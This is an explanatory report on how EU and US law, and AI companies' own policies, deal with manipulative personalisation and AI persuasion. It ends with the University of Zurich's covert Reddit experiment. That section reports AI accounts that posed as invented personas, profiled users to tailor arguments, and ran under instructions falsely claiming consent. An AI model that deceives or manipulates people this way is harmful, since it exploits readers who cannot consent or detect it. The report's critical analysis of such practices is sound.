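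In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, it postponed obligations for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* states that the new prohibitions cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and apply from 2 December 2026. Neither prohibition concerns the manipulation of people's choices.

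### Limits on data, advertising and design

Other European rules restrict what companies may know or how they may reach people. Data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions that significantly affect them. Cohen notes that official guidance applies this right to advertising that targets people in financial difficulty with high-interest loans. But a company can get around it by obtaining consent, and someone who accepts a privacy notice can hardly foresee that her overdraft records will determine when she gets a loan offer.

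The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, and from using sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to target ads at anyone. Financial distress isn't on the legal list of sensitive data, so this ban wouldn't stop a lender from targeting people by their overdrafts. The DSA also prohibits deceptive or manipulative interface design on platforms, and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems create.

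The EU's rules on political advertising are stricter about data. Since October 2025, anyone who targets online political ads may use personal data only if they collected it from the person concerned, with that person's explicit consent. They may not use sensitive data to profile people or target anyone who is more than a year below voting age. These rules would have barred Cambridge Analytica from using data about the friends of people who took its quiz. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU instead of complying. The rules do less to limit the kind of persuasion that worked best in the chatbot trials, which was giving people facts, because a chatbot can give everyone the same facts without using personal data.

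In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), €120 million, on the social network X. Part of the case concerned the blue tick next to users' names, which used to mean that the platform had verified who they were. X began selling the tick to subscribers without changing its appearance. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account. The tick misled everyone in the same way, so the Commission could prove this part of its case without examining a model of anyone's behaviour.

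Cases about personalised influence are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Isola (2026) explains in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that such systems combine design with data about what holds each user's attention, and that users keep scrolling partly because they can't predict when something rewarding will appear. This resembles how the laboratory adversary steered people by timing their rewards. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

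The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July, according to Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok in early November to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". A European Commission post (2026) from the end of that month lists TikTok as preliminarily in breach of the DSA. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before any final ruling.

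### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text before it becomes law. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes it as a replacement for the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The Act would ban "dark patterns", interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, and list ten that are always unfair. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the Act would extend the Digital Services Act's bans on profiled advertising to all websites and apps.

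The proposal protects a distressed borrower more against personalised prices than against targeted offers. A trader couldn't use profiling to set personalised prices that are likely to harm a customer it knows with reasonable certainty to be vulnerable. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act* says this covers customers who have suffered misfortunes grave enough to impair their judgement, though the Commission hasn't specified which misfortunes. The corresponding ban on profiled ads protects only minors and people targeted through sensitive data. A lender could therefore send a distressed adult an ordinary loan offer at midnight, at the same price as everyone else's, without breaking either rule.

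Such a practice might still break the general ban on unfair practices in the EU's draft Digital Fairness Act. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that if a practice mainly affects vulnerable people, and the trader could have foreseen their vulnerability, regulators would judge it from the point of view of an average member of that group. WH Partners' *The Digital Fairness Act And Online Gambling* (2026) notes that existing consumer law can already apply to a trader that exploits a known weakness, such as poor impulse control.

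The bans on profiled ads and prices don't require traders to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it could also let a lender avoid the rule on prices by not checking who is in distress. Regulators could reduce the incentive not to check by requiring lenders to measure harm in a random sample of customers who agree to take part.

### American consumer-protection cases

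American regulators have mostly relied on general consumer law, which applies whether or not a company uses AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons that led players to buy things by accident.

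In September 2025, Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement over FTC accusations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. According to the FTC, Amazon's managers slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because those changes hurt profits. If so, they knew that the design reduced cancellations and kept it for that reason. This knowledge wasn't illegal, but it helped the FTC argue that the design was deliberate.

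In 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users about what data its quiz app collected. The case concerned how the firm obtained the data, so the agency didn't need to establish whether the data had changed anyone's vote.

A consumer finance law that bans "abusive" practices would best cover the midnight offer. These practices include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's inability to protect her own interests. This describes the lender's conduct, and a regulator would not need to prove deception or analyse the lender's software. But the law depends on an agency to enforce it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped many of its cases in 2025.

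### What AI companies forbid and what they test for

AI companies also set rules for themselves and their customers. In a safety framework, a company commits to checking whether its models have dangerous abilities. In a usage policy, it tells customers what they may not do with the models. Three leading companies have dealt with manipulation differently.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk. A revision in April 2025 dropped it, so the framework no longer committed OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a model was before releasing it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

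In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how the company might test for this, but the average effects they report can hide a strong influence on a few people.

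Anthropic left persuasion out of the thresholds in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that researchers didn't yet understand the ability well enough. In September 2025 it replaced a broad ban on using its models for campaigning and lobbying with a narrower one on deceptive uses and voter targeting. A campaign may now use the models to draft a leaflet, but not to choose which voters get it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

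These policies apply only to people who use the companies' models, so they do not cover a lender that runs a causal forest on its own computers.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers studying influence also have to decide whom they may experiment on. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments.

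Some comments responded only to the text of the post. For others, a second language model inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their posting history, and the AI tailored its argument to that profile. A third kind imitated comments that had earned deltas. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the personalised comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and the imitations 9 percent. Human commenters earned one about 3 percent of the time. The small gain from personal details fits the results of the large British trials, though a few hundred posts are too few to measure it precisely.

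The researchers informed the forum's moderators about the experiment, and the moderators told members in April 2025. Many members were furious. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and members had come to argue with people. The AI had also invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The moderators also complained that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the university's ethics commission.

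The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared, that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. The ethics commission had warned them beforehand that the study would be exceptionally difficult. It had also advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The university at first considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to prevent publication, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance.

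The secrecy had scientific value because it made the study more realistic. Participants in the British trials knew that they were in a study and were paid to keep talking, whereas these users had chosen the conversation and believed it was real. But to get that realism, the researchers used a model of each person to influence them and hid both the model and the purpose, which is what they wanted to warn people about. Other readers of the threads also saw the invented stories, and nobody could ask them for consent or reliably find them afterwards.

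The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a copy of the forum's old posts, without experimenting on its members. That approach can show whether readers find an AI's arguments convincing, but not whether the AI would change the mind of the person who wrote the post. To measure that more ethically, researchers could recruit members months in advance, without telling them when an AI would reply, and explain everything at the end. Volunteers might be more wary than other members, which would make the results less realistic. The researchers would still need the moderators' permission, since other people would read the replies.
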